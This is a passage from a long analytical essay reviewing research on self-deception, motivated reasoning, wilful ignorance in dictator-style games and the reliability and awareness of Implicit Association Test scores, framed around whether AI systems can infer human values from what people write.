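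The cold-water experiment comes closer than the voice recordings to showing people who deny a motive that guided their behaviour. But the students denied only that they had tried to influence the test, and would surely have admitted to wanting a long life. Their behaviour was also no more reliable than their words, since the same wish would have misled an observer who took the second immersion as a measure of pain tolerance.

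In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) used a dot-tracking task to study when this kind of self-deception occurs. They argue that it needs a situation vague enough for people to treat something they did on purpose as something that merely happened to them. Cold water meets this condition well because few people think they can control when pain becomes unbearable. It is harder to see choosing a job with a grander title and a lower salary as something that merely happened, though a man can still tell himself that he chose it for the work.

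### Cheating and forgetting that you cheated

In the best-known recent experiments, described in *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception*, Chance, Norton and colleagues (2011) studied what people conclude about themselves after a chance to cheat on a test. In the first of the four experiments, 76 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took a short maths test, and half had an answer key at the bottom of the page. Everyone then predicted their score on another test without a key. According to National Geographic's *People don't know when they're lying to themselves*, those who had seen the answers expected to score 81%, and the others 72%.

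In a follow-up, *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015) gave people an answer key for the first of four tests. On the second test, people's predictions exceeded their scores by about 0.73 standard deviations, even though they had looked through the test and could see that it had no answers. The gap fell to 0.35 on the third test and was too small to distinguish from chance on the fourth, so if these people had deceived themselves, two disappointing scores were enough to undo it.

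Both papers have the same four authors, and investigators have found serious problems in other work by two of them, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely. In *Data Falsificada #5* (2026), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn recount that journals retracted four of Gino's papers and that Harvard dismissed her after finding evidence of data tampering, and they add evidence of fraud in a fifth paper, on leadership. Gino has denied falsifying data. The same three researchers reported in *Artificial Deadlines* (2026) that someone had tampered with the data behind a 2002 paper on procrastination by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" and said his records could not resolve them. The journal retracted the paper within days (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026).

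These findings do not concern the self-deception papers. However, the website Many Co-Authors, where Gino's co-authors report who handled the data in their joint work, lists her as involved in collecting the data for three of the four studies in the 2011 paper. Nobody has vetted these reports. Her co-authors say that she collected none of the data for the 2015 follow-up. It would be unfair to treat either paper as discredited, though relying heavily on these two alone would be unwise.

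Other studies have found similar results. In *The Influence of Self-Control and Social Status on Self-Deception*, people who had received hints to the answers on one test predicted higher scores on the next than people who had not, and higher scores than they went on to get. Stanley, Stone and Marsh (2020), in *Cheaters claim they knew the answers all along*, found across three studies that people were more likely to say they had known an answer when they had probably cheated on that question. Researchers at Penn State gave participants (204, according to PsyPost) an online intelligence test that highlighted the right answers for some of them. Those who could cheat tended to credit their intelligence for their scores, although their results on a second test suggested otherwise.

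The overestimates therefore look real, but they may not be self-deception. An answer often seems obvious once you have seen it, so people may honestly overrate what they knew without any wish to feel clever. Others may predict a high score because a low one would amount to confessing. The Munich experiment handles both problems better, because everyone took the same test and gained most by privately stating their real opinion.

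Researchers study beliefs about test scores and voices partly because they can check them. They have no direct way to check how much a man cares about status, so to show that he is wrong about it, they need other evidence of what he wants. For example, before he makes a real choice between a better-paid job and one with a grander title, they could ask him to predict privately which he will take, and pay him if he is right. If he and others like him kept predicting wrongly, and did so more often when indifference to status would impress an audience, that would be good evidence of a preference they sincerely deny. None of these experiments on voices, cold water, test answers or persuasion included such a test.

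## Does motivated reasoning hide preferences or only bend beliefs?

A man who badly wants a house may skim the surveyor's report and read the estate agent's brochure closely. This is motivated reasoning, and it is much more common than the elaborate self-deceptions that philosophers discuss. If it only distorts beliefs, the people who do it are like Sid, who was wrong about Roz but not about what he wanted. The case against learning values from text requires that motivated reasoning also hides what people want. The best evidence on whether it does comes from experiments in which people choose not to find out whether they are hurting someone.

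### How a wish affects reasoning

Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where someone wants the right answer, from directional goals, where someone wants a particular answer. People with accuracy goals usually think harder. For example, people who expect to justify their judgements to others rely less on first impressions, but only if they learn that they will have to justify them before they see the evidence.

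People with a directional goal search their memories for beliefs and rules that support the answer they want. A student who hopes to do well at university may recall more of her successes than her failures, and may form a theory about why her personality suits academic work. In Kunda's account, people still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't find enough support for it. They keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they don't notice how selective their search was.

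In the 1970s, critics argued that every result attributed to motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. For example, a student who has usually done well has good reason to expect success, whether or not she wants it. Kunda replied by describing how a motive could work through ordinary memory and reasoning, but researchers still needed a way to tell a wish from an expectation.

### Why disagreement does not prove a motive

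Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a claim after seeing evidence is proportional to its earlier probability times how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true. Two people who follow this rule perfectly can still judge the same evidence very differently.

Suppose Ann and Bob read a study which finds that a gun law reduced homicides. Beforehand, Ann thought the law was 80% likely to work, and Bob thought it was 20% likely. They agree that half of all studies are careful and always get the right answer, while the other half are careless and no better than a coin toss. Out of 100 such studies, Ann expects 40 to be careful and favourable to the law (80% of 50) and 25 to be careless and favourable (half of 50), so she thinks this study is 62% likely to be careful (40 out of 65). Bob expects 10 and 25, which gives him 29% (10 out of 35). If the study had found that the law failed,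 their figures would have been swapped.

Two people can each trust a study more when it suits their side without letting their wishes affect their judgment. Many psychologists have nonetheless treated that pattern as the sign of motivated reasoning. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that standard experiments often cannot support this conclusion. When researchers change a study's finding, they change both how welcome it is to the reader and how well it fits what the reader already believed. The results could therefore come from either wishes or prior beliefs, an identification problem that a larger sample would not solve.

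The problem affects one of the best-known experiments in the field. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues gave people a table of results that was easy to misread. One version showed how many people's rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. Reading it correctly meant comparing proportions. If 200 of 300 people improve with the cream and 80 of 100 improve without it, the cream looks harmful, even though more people improved with it. People who were good with numbers did much better on this version. When the same figures were presented as the results of a gun-control ban, answers divided along political lines, and the division was larger among people who were good with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their reasoning skills to protect the beliefs of their political group.

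Other researchers have struggled to reproduce this. Ballarini and Sloman reported an early failure in 2017. In a letter published by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018), Kahan objected that their sample differed from the original in size and in its spread of numeracy and ideology. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2024 philosophy paper, lists five later studies that did not find the effect, including *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) and a 2023 study by Stagnaro and colleagues that took complaints about earlier replications into account. Even a successful replication would not solve the identification problem, because someone who already has good reason to think gun control works should double-check a table that seems to show the opposite.

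The experiment in Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020) avoids the problem. One question gave the American murder rate in 2008, 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave their median belief, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A Republican who said 60, for example, would then see a message saying that the answer was greater than 60 or less than 60. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and he had to estimate the chance that it came from the truthful one.

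By his own account, "greater" and "less" were equally likely to be true, so the truthful and lying sources were equally likely to send either message. He should therefore trust both messages equally. The same holds for a Democrat whose median is 45, because each message compares the true figure with the person's own median guess. If people still put more trust in the message that suits their party, their prior beliefs about the murder rate cannot explain it.

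Thaler tested this on 897 Americans who preferred one of the two main parties, using nine political questions and a bonus that rewarded honest estimates. They rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages about neutral matters, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. People also revised their own guesses more often after welcome messages, which suggests they were not just expressing support for their party. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the results.

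This is good evidence that wishes moderately bias beliefs, but the participants' wishes weren't hidden. They had told Thaler which party they preferred, and most would surely have admitted hoping that party was right.

Bent beliefs can still distort what people say they want, because people want many things as a means to something else. A man may ask for longer prison sentences because he wrongly believes that murders have doubled. His request is a poor guide to what he would want if he knew the facts, but an AI could learn what that is by checking the crime figures and asking what he hopes longer sentences will achieve. Thaler also suggests that errors are a clue to motives, since people who have reasoned towards a conclusion for years tend to err in the direction they favour. An AI could look for such errors in what people write.

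### Choosing not to know

A shopper who never asks how a cheap shirt was made can enjoy the low price without deciding whether she minds. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied this kind of situation using a game with real money. One player chose between option A, which paid her $6 and an anonymous stranger $1, and option B, which paid them $5 each. When players could see all the payoffs, 74% chose B.

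Other players saw only their own payoffs, $6 for A and $5 for B. They knew that a coin toss had chosen between two versions of the stranger's payoffs. In the conflicting version, the stranger's payoffs were the same as before. In the aligned version, the stranger got $5 from A and $1 from B, so A was better for both of them. Players could click a button to find out which version they were in, at no charge. A player who wanted to be fair had good reason to click, but 44% did not. In the conflicting version, 63% took the extra dollar, compared with 26% of the players who had been shown both sets of payoffs.

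Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a short comment with the same main title, tested whether players had only been avoiding the effort and delay of an extra click. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payoffs and one that did not, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. They also kept the experimenters from knowing who had chosen what. The pattern was much the same, though only 27 people made choices.

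| Share taking $6 when it cost the stranger $4 | Original experiment | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| All payoffs shown | 26% | 22% |
| Stranger's payoffs hidden, all players | 63% | 78% |
| Hidden, players who looked | 25% | 60% |
| Hidden, players who did not look | 100% | 100% |

Many others have since run versions of the game, and *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. It found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choice affected someone else. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when everyone had it. This drop is much smaller than in the original experiment, but with so many decisions it is unlikely to be due to chance.

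The rate of avoidance depends heavily on the set-up. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, looked at 14 of the studies in that meta-analysis and found rates from 16% to 73%. Avoidance is most common when players stay ignorant by default, drops when they must choose whether to see the payoffs, and drops further when they see the payoffs unless they opt out. Some studies, including ones with Norwegian participants and ones involving donations, found no effect. If the game measured a fixed amount of hidden selfishness, the set-up should not change the rate this much.

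### Selfishness, self-image or inattention?

One explanation, which Larson and Capra lean towards, is that many players care little about the stranger and give up the dollar only because the situation presses them to. Their choices under ignorance then reveal a selfish preference that they would deny and perhaps do not recognise. But a purely selfish player would take the $6 even with all the payoffs in view, so this explanation must also account for what stops people when they know the consequences. Dana and colleagues concluded that people dislike appearing unfair, "either to themselves or others".

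The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed a theory of how people could care about appearing fair to themselves. They treat a person's identity as a set of beliefs about her own traits and values. She cannot observe those traits and values directly, so she judges them partly by what she does, and she sometimes acts so that she can believe something about herself. *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) applies this idea to the game, using a model to show how even deliberately chosen ignorance can protect a person's self-image.

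As a simplified example, suppose 60% of people are kind and would never knowingly take a dollar that costs a stranger four, while the other 40% are selfish. A player who looks and then takes the dollar learns that she is selfish. But suppose a third of kind people, 20% of everyone, fail to look because they are busy or confused, and all the selfish people avoid looking. A player who did not look can then give herself a one in three chance of being kind (20 out of 60). She can tell herself that she would have done the right thing if she had known, but only because some people have innocent reasons for not looking.

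Players may instead stay ignorant for innocent reasons, such as confusion, laziness or inattention. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2021) tested this with 4,626 people across four studies. In the control condition, the player divided money between two strangers and got nothing herself from either option, so she had no selfish choice to excuse. Even so, 41% to 55% of players stayed ignorant, compared with 62% to 72% when their own money was at stake. By this comparison, concern about self-image explains at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the usual game.

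Exley and Kessler also tried a version in which the player earned the same amount from both options, so helping the stranger cost her nothing. Between 44% and 47% still did not look at the payoffs. Selfishness doesn't easily explain this, because when other players saw the payoffs from the start, 92% chose the option that paid the stranger more. When players first had to say whether they wanted to see the payoffs, the share who stayed ignorant fell from 47% to 25%. Most of these people seem willing to help a stranger when they are shown the payoffs, even though many don't choose to look at them.

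Inattention cannot be the whole explanation either. In *Self-image and strategic ignorance in moral dilemmas*, an earlier version of their paper, Grossman and van der Weele reported that many people looked at the stranger's payoffs only after making their choice, and some paid to stay ignorant. A player who had not noticed the button would not pay to avoid it, and a purely selfish player would have no reason to pay, since she could look and still take the $6. This behaviour makes sense for someone who wants both the money and a good opinion of herself.

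The three explanations probably apply to different people, though sometimes more than one applies to the same person. About a quarter of the original players took the dollar openly, so they were not hiding anything from themselves. Inattention explains much of the remaining ignorance, and a smaller part seems to reflect a real disowned preference, the wish to think well of oneself while giving up little money. It is still hard to tell whether players who protect their self-image also care about the stranger, because either motive would lead them to share when they know the payoffs.

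An AI that learned only from the games with open payoffs would overestimate how far people will go to be fair. If it learned only from the games with hidden payoffs, it would mistake a good deal of inattention for selfishness. Researchers distinguished these explanations without brain recordings, by changing what players knew and whose money was at stake and then comparing their choices. *Wigglers and the Willing*, a recent preprint, extends this approach to individuals. Each person divides money in three games: one between herself and someone else, one between two other people, and one in which she can plausibly deny responsibility. The points at which she switches from one option to the other in each game measure how much she uses the excuse.

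People can also describe the motive in words, at least when it is someone else's. While the choosers in Larson and Capra's experiment opened their folders, the players waiting for their money had to write down why someone might prefer not to look. One suggested that the chooser wanted "to remain blind to what they are doing to the other person".

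## What does the Implicit Association Test measure, and is it unconscious?

The experiments on wilful ignorance inferred motives from choices about money. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to infer attitudes from how quickly people sort items. If that inference were sound, the test could provide the measurement required by the third premise of the case against learning values from text alone. Researchers largely agree on how the test works and how stable its scores are, but they disagree about what the scores reflect and whether people already know what their own will be.

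### The sorting task

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the test with a thought experiment. A person starts with an easy task, which is to say "hello" to male faces and male names and "goodbye" to female faces and female names, as fast as possible. Then the rule for the names flips, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names. Most people would now slow down or make mistakes, because they strongly associate faces with names of the same gender. The extra time measures the strength of that association.

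The original race version used two keys on a keyboard and had five steps:

1. The person sorts first names, pressing the left key for names more common among Black Americans, such as Latonya, and the right key for names more common among White Americans, such as Katie.
2. The person sorts words, pressing left for pleasant ones, such as "lucky", and right for unpleasant ones, such as "poison".
3. Names and words alternate. The left key now serves for Black names and pleasant words, and the right key for White names and unpleasant words.
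4. The person practises the names alone with the sides swapped.
5. Names and words alternate again, but White names now share the left key with pleasant words, and Black names share the right key with unpleasant ones.

Someone who is faster in step 5 than in step 3 seems to find it easier to pair White with pleasant. Half the participants do the two combined tasks in the opposite order, because the order can slightly affect the result. Today's standard version splits each combined task into a block of 20 trials and a block of 40, for a total of seven blocks and 190 trials.

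Greenwald and colleagues first checked that students found it easier to pair flowers than insects with pleasant words. Then 26 White students took the race version. On average, they were 179 milliseconds faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did. On one of the questionnaires, 19 of them expressed no racial preference or a preference for Black people, yet all but one of those 19 showed a preference for White names on the test. If these students were sincere and the test was right, they had a disowned preference. If they were being polite, they had a concealed one, and the test would give the same score.

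### From milliseconds to a score

Researchers now report the result as a D score, and *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) sets out how to calculate it. Researchers discard any response slower than ten seconds and drop anyone who gave more than a tenth of their answers in under 300 milliseconds. They then subtract the average response time in one combined task from the average in the other, and divide the difference by the standard deviation of all the times across both tasks. They do this once for the two short blocks and once for the two long ones, and average the results.

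Suppose a woman averages 700 milliseconds in the short block that pairs White with pleasant and 850 in the short block that pairs Black with pleasant. If the standard deviation of her response times is 300, dividing the difference by it gives 150/300 = 0.5. In the long blocks she averages 680 and 770, with the same standard deviation, which gives 90/300 = 0.3. Her D score is the average of the two results, 0.4, on a scale from −2 to 2. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps people from getting high scores just because they are generally slow or erratic.

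Greenwald and colleagues took a score of zero to mean no preference. In 2015 Blanton and colleagues argued that the neutral point on the race test is about half a standard deviation higher. If so, the test overstates the share of people who prefer White people by about 30%. Cvencek, Meltzoff and colleagues tested the zero point in *Meta-Analytic Use of Balanced Identity Theory to Validate the Implicit Association Test*, using 36 studies in which people took three related IATs. If women associate themselves with being female, those who associate being female with warmth should tend to associate themselves with warmth too. The correlation between those two associations with warmth should disappear in a group that, on average, has no link between self and female. Across the studies, it disappeared almost exactly where the average score for that link was zero. This is good evidence that zero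 means equally strong associations, but someone with equal associations may still prefer one of the two things.

### Does the test replicate?

Someone who says that the IAT replicates may mean that the average score recurs in new samples, that a person gets the same score when retested, or that other implicit measures produce the same result. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

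The average score replicates very well. *Are we capturing individual differences?* (Pennington, Birch-Hurst and colleagues, 2025) reports that 150 British students who took the race test twice, two to three weeks apart, averaged 0.37 the first time and 0.36 the second. In *Awareness and Calibration* (Goedderz and Hahn, 2024), 359 people in Cologne also averaged 0.36.

Individual scores are much less steady. *Implicit Social Cognition* (Greenwald and Lai, 2020) combined the available studies and found an internal consistency of 0.80, meaning that different parts of one sitting agree well, but a test-retest reliability of only 0.50. With a test-retest reliability of 0.50, someone who scores in the upper half one day has about a two in three chance of doing so again, compared with one in two by chance. The students in Britain had a reliability of 0.49 on the test and between 0.70 and 0.77 when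 they reported their racial preferences directly.

A test's average score can be stable even when individual scores are not. If nearly everyone shows an effect to a similar degree, it will appear in any sample, but because people differ so little, random error easily changes their ranking.

Psychologists can use these figures to estimate a range for one person's true score. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability). In the British study this is roughly 0.35 × √0.51, or 0.25, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side of the observed score. The woman who scored 0.4 could therefore have a true score from about −0.09 to 0.89.

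Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, estimated the precision of each person's score separately instead of assuming it was the same for everyone. They drew 2,000 random samples from each person's own trials and recalculated the score each time, which gave an interval for each person's score. They then compared these intervals with the labels that Project Implicit, the website where the public can take the test, formerly attached to scores on the race test.

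| D score | Project Implicit's former label | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bias | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| 0.15 | Weak bias | −0.21 to 0.51 |
| 0.35 | Moderate bias | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| 0.65 | Strong bias | 0.36 to 0.94 |

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they come from a single sitting and leave out day-to-day variation. Project Implicit has since changed its feedback. Greenwald and colleagues also say that a single score is not accurate enough to diagnose a person, and they compare it to a single blood pressure reading. Averaging eight tests taken over two years raised the reliability to 0.89. An assistant could in principle ask its user to complete 1,520 trials, but the results would give a fairly precise measure of only one association.

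How closely other implicit measures agree with the IAT depends on the topic. One such measure is evaluative priming, in which a face appears briefly before a word and researchers measure how much it speeds up or slows down the person's judgement of the word as good or bad. In the data that Cummins and Hussey reanalysed, from 23,413 visitors to Project Implicit, such measures agreed strongly about politics, moderately about race and only weakly about self-esteem. Most people will happily state their political preferences, so implicit measures are least needed for that topic.

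The disagreement arises partly because the alternatives to the IAT are imprecise. The share of people whose score differed detectably from zero was 58 percentage points higher for the IAT than for evaluative priming. But Cummins and Hussey also doubt that the tests measure the same thing. They think researchers may have assumed so because the tests are all called "implicit measures", although the main similarity between them is that they don't ask the person directly.

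### Association, attitude, culture or skill?

Greenwald and colleagues describe the test as a measure of association. Few critics deny that people find some pairings easier than others, but there is disagreement about why. Greenwald and colleagues raised one rival explanation in 1998, that the White students were less familiar with the Black names. People tend to like what is familiar, and they are slow to sort what is unfamiliar. The 2021 guide warns that a category will wrongly appear to be disliked if its examples are unfamiliar or hard to classify. In one experiment it describes, researchers used nettles, skunkweed and poison ivy as the flowers, and a butterfly, a grasshopper and a firefly as the insects, and got different results than with typical examples. The score therefore depends partly on which examples the researcher picks.

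A person may also learn an association from other people without sharing their opinion. Someone who has watched hundreds of films with Black criminals might be quicker to pair Black faces with unpleasant words, even while thinking the films unjust. Researchers have found similar associations in the statistics of ordinary text, as one would expect if many of them come from the surrounding culture. To get closer to personal attitudes, Olson and Fazio replaced the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "I like" and "I don't like". Other researchers have used "I want" and "I do not want", in one case after making people thirsty with salty crackers.

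These last versions come closest to what value learning needs, but most of the evidence comes from the standard test, which pairs things with good and bad. A vegetarian who grew up eating bacon may always associate it with pleasure and still not want any. Counting that association as a hidden preference would require a reason to rank it above her decision not to eat bacon, and her sorting speed on the test is not such a reason.

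Scores could also reflect how well people handle the task. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) used a mathematical model to separate the influence of associations from the processes that help people answer accurately. The accuracy-related processes were fairly stable from one occasion to the next, but the associations were not. Some of the consistency in a person's scores may therefore come from skill at sorting quickly.

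The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack based the best-known critique of the test on a related idea, method variance, which is the part of a score that comes from the measurement method. For example, someone who finds it hard to switch between rules may slow down more in the harder combined task of every IAT, whatever its subject. Scores on two IATs would then correlate for a reason unrelated to attitudes.

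Greenwald and colleagues concluded in 1998 that IATs and questionnaires measure different things, because the questionnaires in their race experiment correlated with one another at an average of 0.50 but with the IATs at only 0.14. Schimmack argues that measures of the same type correlate partly because they share a method, so the same pattern could appear if everyone had just one attitude. Showing that a separate implicit attitude exists would require several different implicit methods to agree with each other more than they agree with self-report. Schimmack reanalysed studies that had used several methods and found little or no sign of this. Schimmack also estimated that only about 20% of the variance in race IAT scores reflects racial preferences.

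Schimmack's case depends on more than random error. Goedderz and Hahn put the usual correlation between IATs about social groups and self-report at roughly 0.20 to 0.29. With reliabilities of 0.50 for the test and 0.75 for self-report, the highest expected correlation is 0.61, so an observed 0.25 implies an underlying correlation of about 0.41. Schimmack can attribute the remaining gap to method variance, while defenders of the test can attribute it to a real difference between what people associate and what they say. The choice greatly affects the estimated uncertainty of a person's score. If everything except the attitude counts as error, as in Schimmack's calculation, a score of 0.30 has an interval from −0.51 to 1.11. On the website Replication Index, Schimmack argues that the usual descriptions of the test lead people to overestimate what it can reveal about them.

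Defenders of the test point to results from groups whose attitudes are known in advance. In 1998 the test separated Korean American from Japanese American students better than some questionnaires did, and the separation was wider among students more immersed in their own group's culture. Defenders also regard the zero-point result as evidence of validity, since scores with no psychological meaning should not have fitted the prediction so closely. One published reply to Schimmack accepts that validation is incomplete, but calls the IAT the "best available candidate for measuring automatic judgment at the person level". That may well be true, given how the alternatives performed, but it doesn't show that the test is good enough to use on an individual.

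Pennington, Ploszajski and colleagues (2023), in *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures*, tested whether race IAT scores are related to other quick social reactions, as they should be if the test captures something that guides how people treat each other. They gave 226 students the IAT and then a series of tasks, such as lifting a finger on cue while watching a White person's hand make the same movement or a different one. People tend to imitate such movements without intending to, and some earlier studies had found that they imitate members of their own group more. Other tasks measured how well students recognised emotions and worked out what someone else could see. A second experiment with 237 people used both Black and White actors.

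In both experiments, students with higher pro-White IAT scores reported sharing White people's positive feelings more. But for the imitation, emotion and perspective tasks, the correlations with the IAT were close enough to zero that Pennington and colleagues could rule out all but small ones. This is only weak evidence against the test as a general measure of automatic social responses. In the first experiment, the imitation task had an internal consistency of only 0.16, so hardly anything could have correlated with it.

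### Do scores describe people or places?

Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg proposed in 2017 that scores reflect situations more than people, a view they called the bias of crowds. On this view, a person's surroundings bring associations to mind. A man may score high after watching the local news and low after lunch with a Black colleague, while his town's average stays the same because the town keeps exposing people to the same things. This would explain why the average scores of American states are much more stable than their residents' individual scores.

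Stable averages, however, do not show whether individual scores fluctuate because of the situation or because the test is noisy, since averaging also removes random error. Suppose that differences between states account for just 1% of the variation in scores, and that 10,000 people take the test in each state every year. The chance variation in a state's average would be about a hundredth as large as the real variation between states, so in either case the averages would correlate at about 0.99 from one year to the next.

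A better clue is how reliability changes with time. If scores depend on people's surroundings, two tests on the same afternoon should agree more than two tests a year apart. Greenwald and Lai found that reliability was about as high at the longest intervals as within two days. This fits Connor and Evers's 2020 view that people have stable associations and the test measures them badly. But the drop in reliability from 0.80 within a sitting to 0.50 across sittings also needs an explanation. Greenwald and colleagues interpret this to mean that 30% of the variance is systematic within a sitting but doesn't carry over to the next. It could come from mood, something the person has just seen, or a way of doing the task that they happened to adopt. The question remains open, since Elder and colleagues concluded that their results fit either account.

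On either account, an AI that serves one user would learn little about her from a single test. It would need many tests to learn her associations if Connor and Evers are right, and even many tests would mostly reflect where she lives if Payne and colleagues are right.

### Can people predict their own scores?

In 1995 Greenwald and Banaji defined implicit attitudes partly as ones people cannot identify through introspection, and many psychologists later used "implicit" and "unconscious" interchangeably. The 2021 guide uses "implicit" only to describe indirect measurement. It notes that by the early 1990s critics had shown why an indirect measure cannot be treated as a pure measure of unconscious processes. The claim that an IAT reveals what people do not know about themselves therefore needs separate evidence.

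Hahn and colleagues tested whether the attitudes measured by the IAT are unconscious in 2014 by asking people to predict their results. Participants first read an explanation of the difference between a spontaneous reaction and a considered opinion. They then looked at the pictures that would appear in five IATs, which compared White people with Asian, Black and Latino people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. They predicted their reaction for each test on a seven-point scale, then took all five. On average, each person's predictions correlated with their scores at about 0.65.

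*Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications from Canada, the United States and Germany. The average correlation between predicted and actual IAT scores was 0.56, with 0.61 in laboratory studies and 0.37 in online ones. Predictions also accounted for the whole relation between IAT scores and ordinary self-reports. This suggests that people may consult their gut reaction when stating an opinion and then add other considerations. Hahn or a close collaborator ran or supervised all of these studies, so independent replication would be valuable.

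People might have made good predictions just by knowing their culture, since anyone could guess that most Germans react more warmly to children than to adults. Goedderz and Hahn therefore repeated the procedure with 105 people and five kinds of baked goods, such as croissants and crispbread, each compared with plain bread. Tastes in baked goods vary more, so cultural knowledge should help less. The average correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.63 for social groups in their German samples, but the difference was not clearly reliable.

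They also paired each participant with a random stranger from the same sample, repeated this 1,000 times, and used both people's predictions to estimate the participant's scores. For social groups, the participant's own predictions had a weight of 0.43 and the stranger's 0.22. For baked goods, the weights were 0.39 and 0.06. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022), 86 people predicted their results on five tests of gender stereotypes, such as linking men with mathematics and women with language. Their own predictions again tracked their results more closely than strangers' predictions did.

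These results make it hard to maintain that IAT scores reflect something wholly hidden from the people tested, but they do not show that people notice when an association affects what they do. A manager might correctly predict that the test will show she associates men with careers, and still not realise that this association made one applicant's file look stronger. The 1998 definition by Greenwald and colleagues concerned this unawareness of what caused a judgement. The shoppers who did not know that position had affected their choice of stockings were unaware in a similar way.

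### Introspection or inference?

A woman who predicts that she will react better to croissants than to crispbread may be sensing a spontaneous reaction, or she may be inferring it from knowing that she likes croissants. A stranger doesn't know that she likes them, so comparing her predictions with a stranger's does not show which she is doing.

*Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes* (Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris, 2024) tested whether people can sense their implicit attitudes or only infer them from lifelong knowledge of themselves. Its four studies, with 4,448 participants, created new attitudes in the laboratory, so that participants had no such knowledge to draw on, and pushed their implicit and stated attitudes in opposite directions. Someone who could sense the implicit attitude should predict it correctly even when it conflicted with the stated one. Participants mostly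 could not do this. Their predictions were either unrelated to their scores or accurate only among those whose two attitudes happened to agree.

*Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined*, a larger account of this work, covers eight experiments with 6,794 participants. On average, people predicted that their implicit attitudes had moved in the same direction as their stated ones, but their implicit attitudes had moved the other way. The relation between individual predictions and scores was 0.38 among people whose implicit and stated attitudes agreed, and 0.11 among those whose attitudes conflicted. This suggests that people infer most of what they know about their scores, chiefly from their stated attitudes.

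The findings from familiar groups do not fit this perfectly. If people inferred their scores only from their stated attitudes, their predictions should add nothing to those attitudes. But in the baked-goods study, stated liking had a weight of 0.30 when used alone and 0.01 once the predictions were included, while the weight of the predictions hardly changed. People could be drawing on other things they know about themselves, such as their upbringing or how they felt the last time they sat next to a stranger on a train. Or an attitude created in a few minutes may be too faint to notice, while one held for decades produces a feeling people can detect. An experiment that built up a conflicting attitude over weeks would help decide between these explanations.

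Whether people sense their reactions or infer them matters less for the case against text than for theories of consciousness, because either way they can put a good deal of what the test measures into words when asked the right question. People give different answers to "How much do you like these people?" and "What will your first reaction to these pictures be?", and their answers to the second are closer to their scores. Kurdi and colleagues' results suggest that asking would often fail when implicit and stated attitudes conflict, which is when a disowned preference would occur. Concealed preferences are a problem for both asking and testing, since people can control or even fake their IAT results, as Pennington and colleagues note.

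### Knowing the pattern but not the level

Hahn and colleagues' participants predicted which of their biases were larger, but they were convinced that all their biases were mild, and milder than other people's. These findings are compatible because a correlation within one person depends only on the pattern of that person's answers, so it can be high even if the person rates every bias as mild.

Suppose Clara scores 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 on three tests that compare White people with other groups, and Dora scores 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. Both predict a slight preference for White people on the first test, no preference on the second, and a slight preference for the other group on the third. Each woman's predictions correlate perfectly with her own scores. But Clara has understated her preference for White people on every test, and nobody could tell from the two women's identical predictions that she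 scores higher than Dora.

In a large-scale comparison of different people on the same test, Goedderz and Hahn found that predictions and scores correlated at only 0.21 for social groups, against 0.39 for baked goods. The scores had the same average size, 0.42, in both domains. The correlations differed because people used the whole scale when making predictions about baked goods, but largely avoided anything stronger than "slightly more positive" for social groups. They predicted some preference in 91% of the tests on baked goods and 71% of those on social groups, although by Project Implicit's threshold of 0.15, the scores showed a preference in 77% and 78%.

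Embarrassment explains part of this, and lack of practice may explain some of the rest. People learn what counts as a strong liking for cake by hearing others say how much they like it, but they seldom hear anyone describe the strength of a racial bias. In *Tell Me Your Biases*, Gödderz (2023), the same psychologist under the German spelling of her name, adds that automatic reactions are often "preconscious", meaning that people can notice them but don't until something draws their attention to them. That would explain why many people are surprised by their results on the race test, and why those who have attended to their reactions beforehand are less surprised.

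The same problem affects anyone who learns about people from what they write. If two users each describe themselves as slightly biased, an AI has little basis for deciding which is more biased, even if both are honest and each knows which groups she reacts to most. An IAT could in principle put them on a common scale. But if each took the test only once, their D scores would have to differ by about 0.7, twice the typical spread among the British students, before the difference clearly exceeded the measurement error.

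## Do implicit measures predict behaviour beyond what people say?

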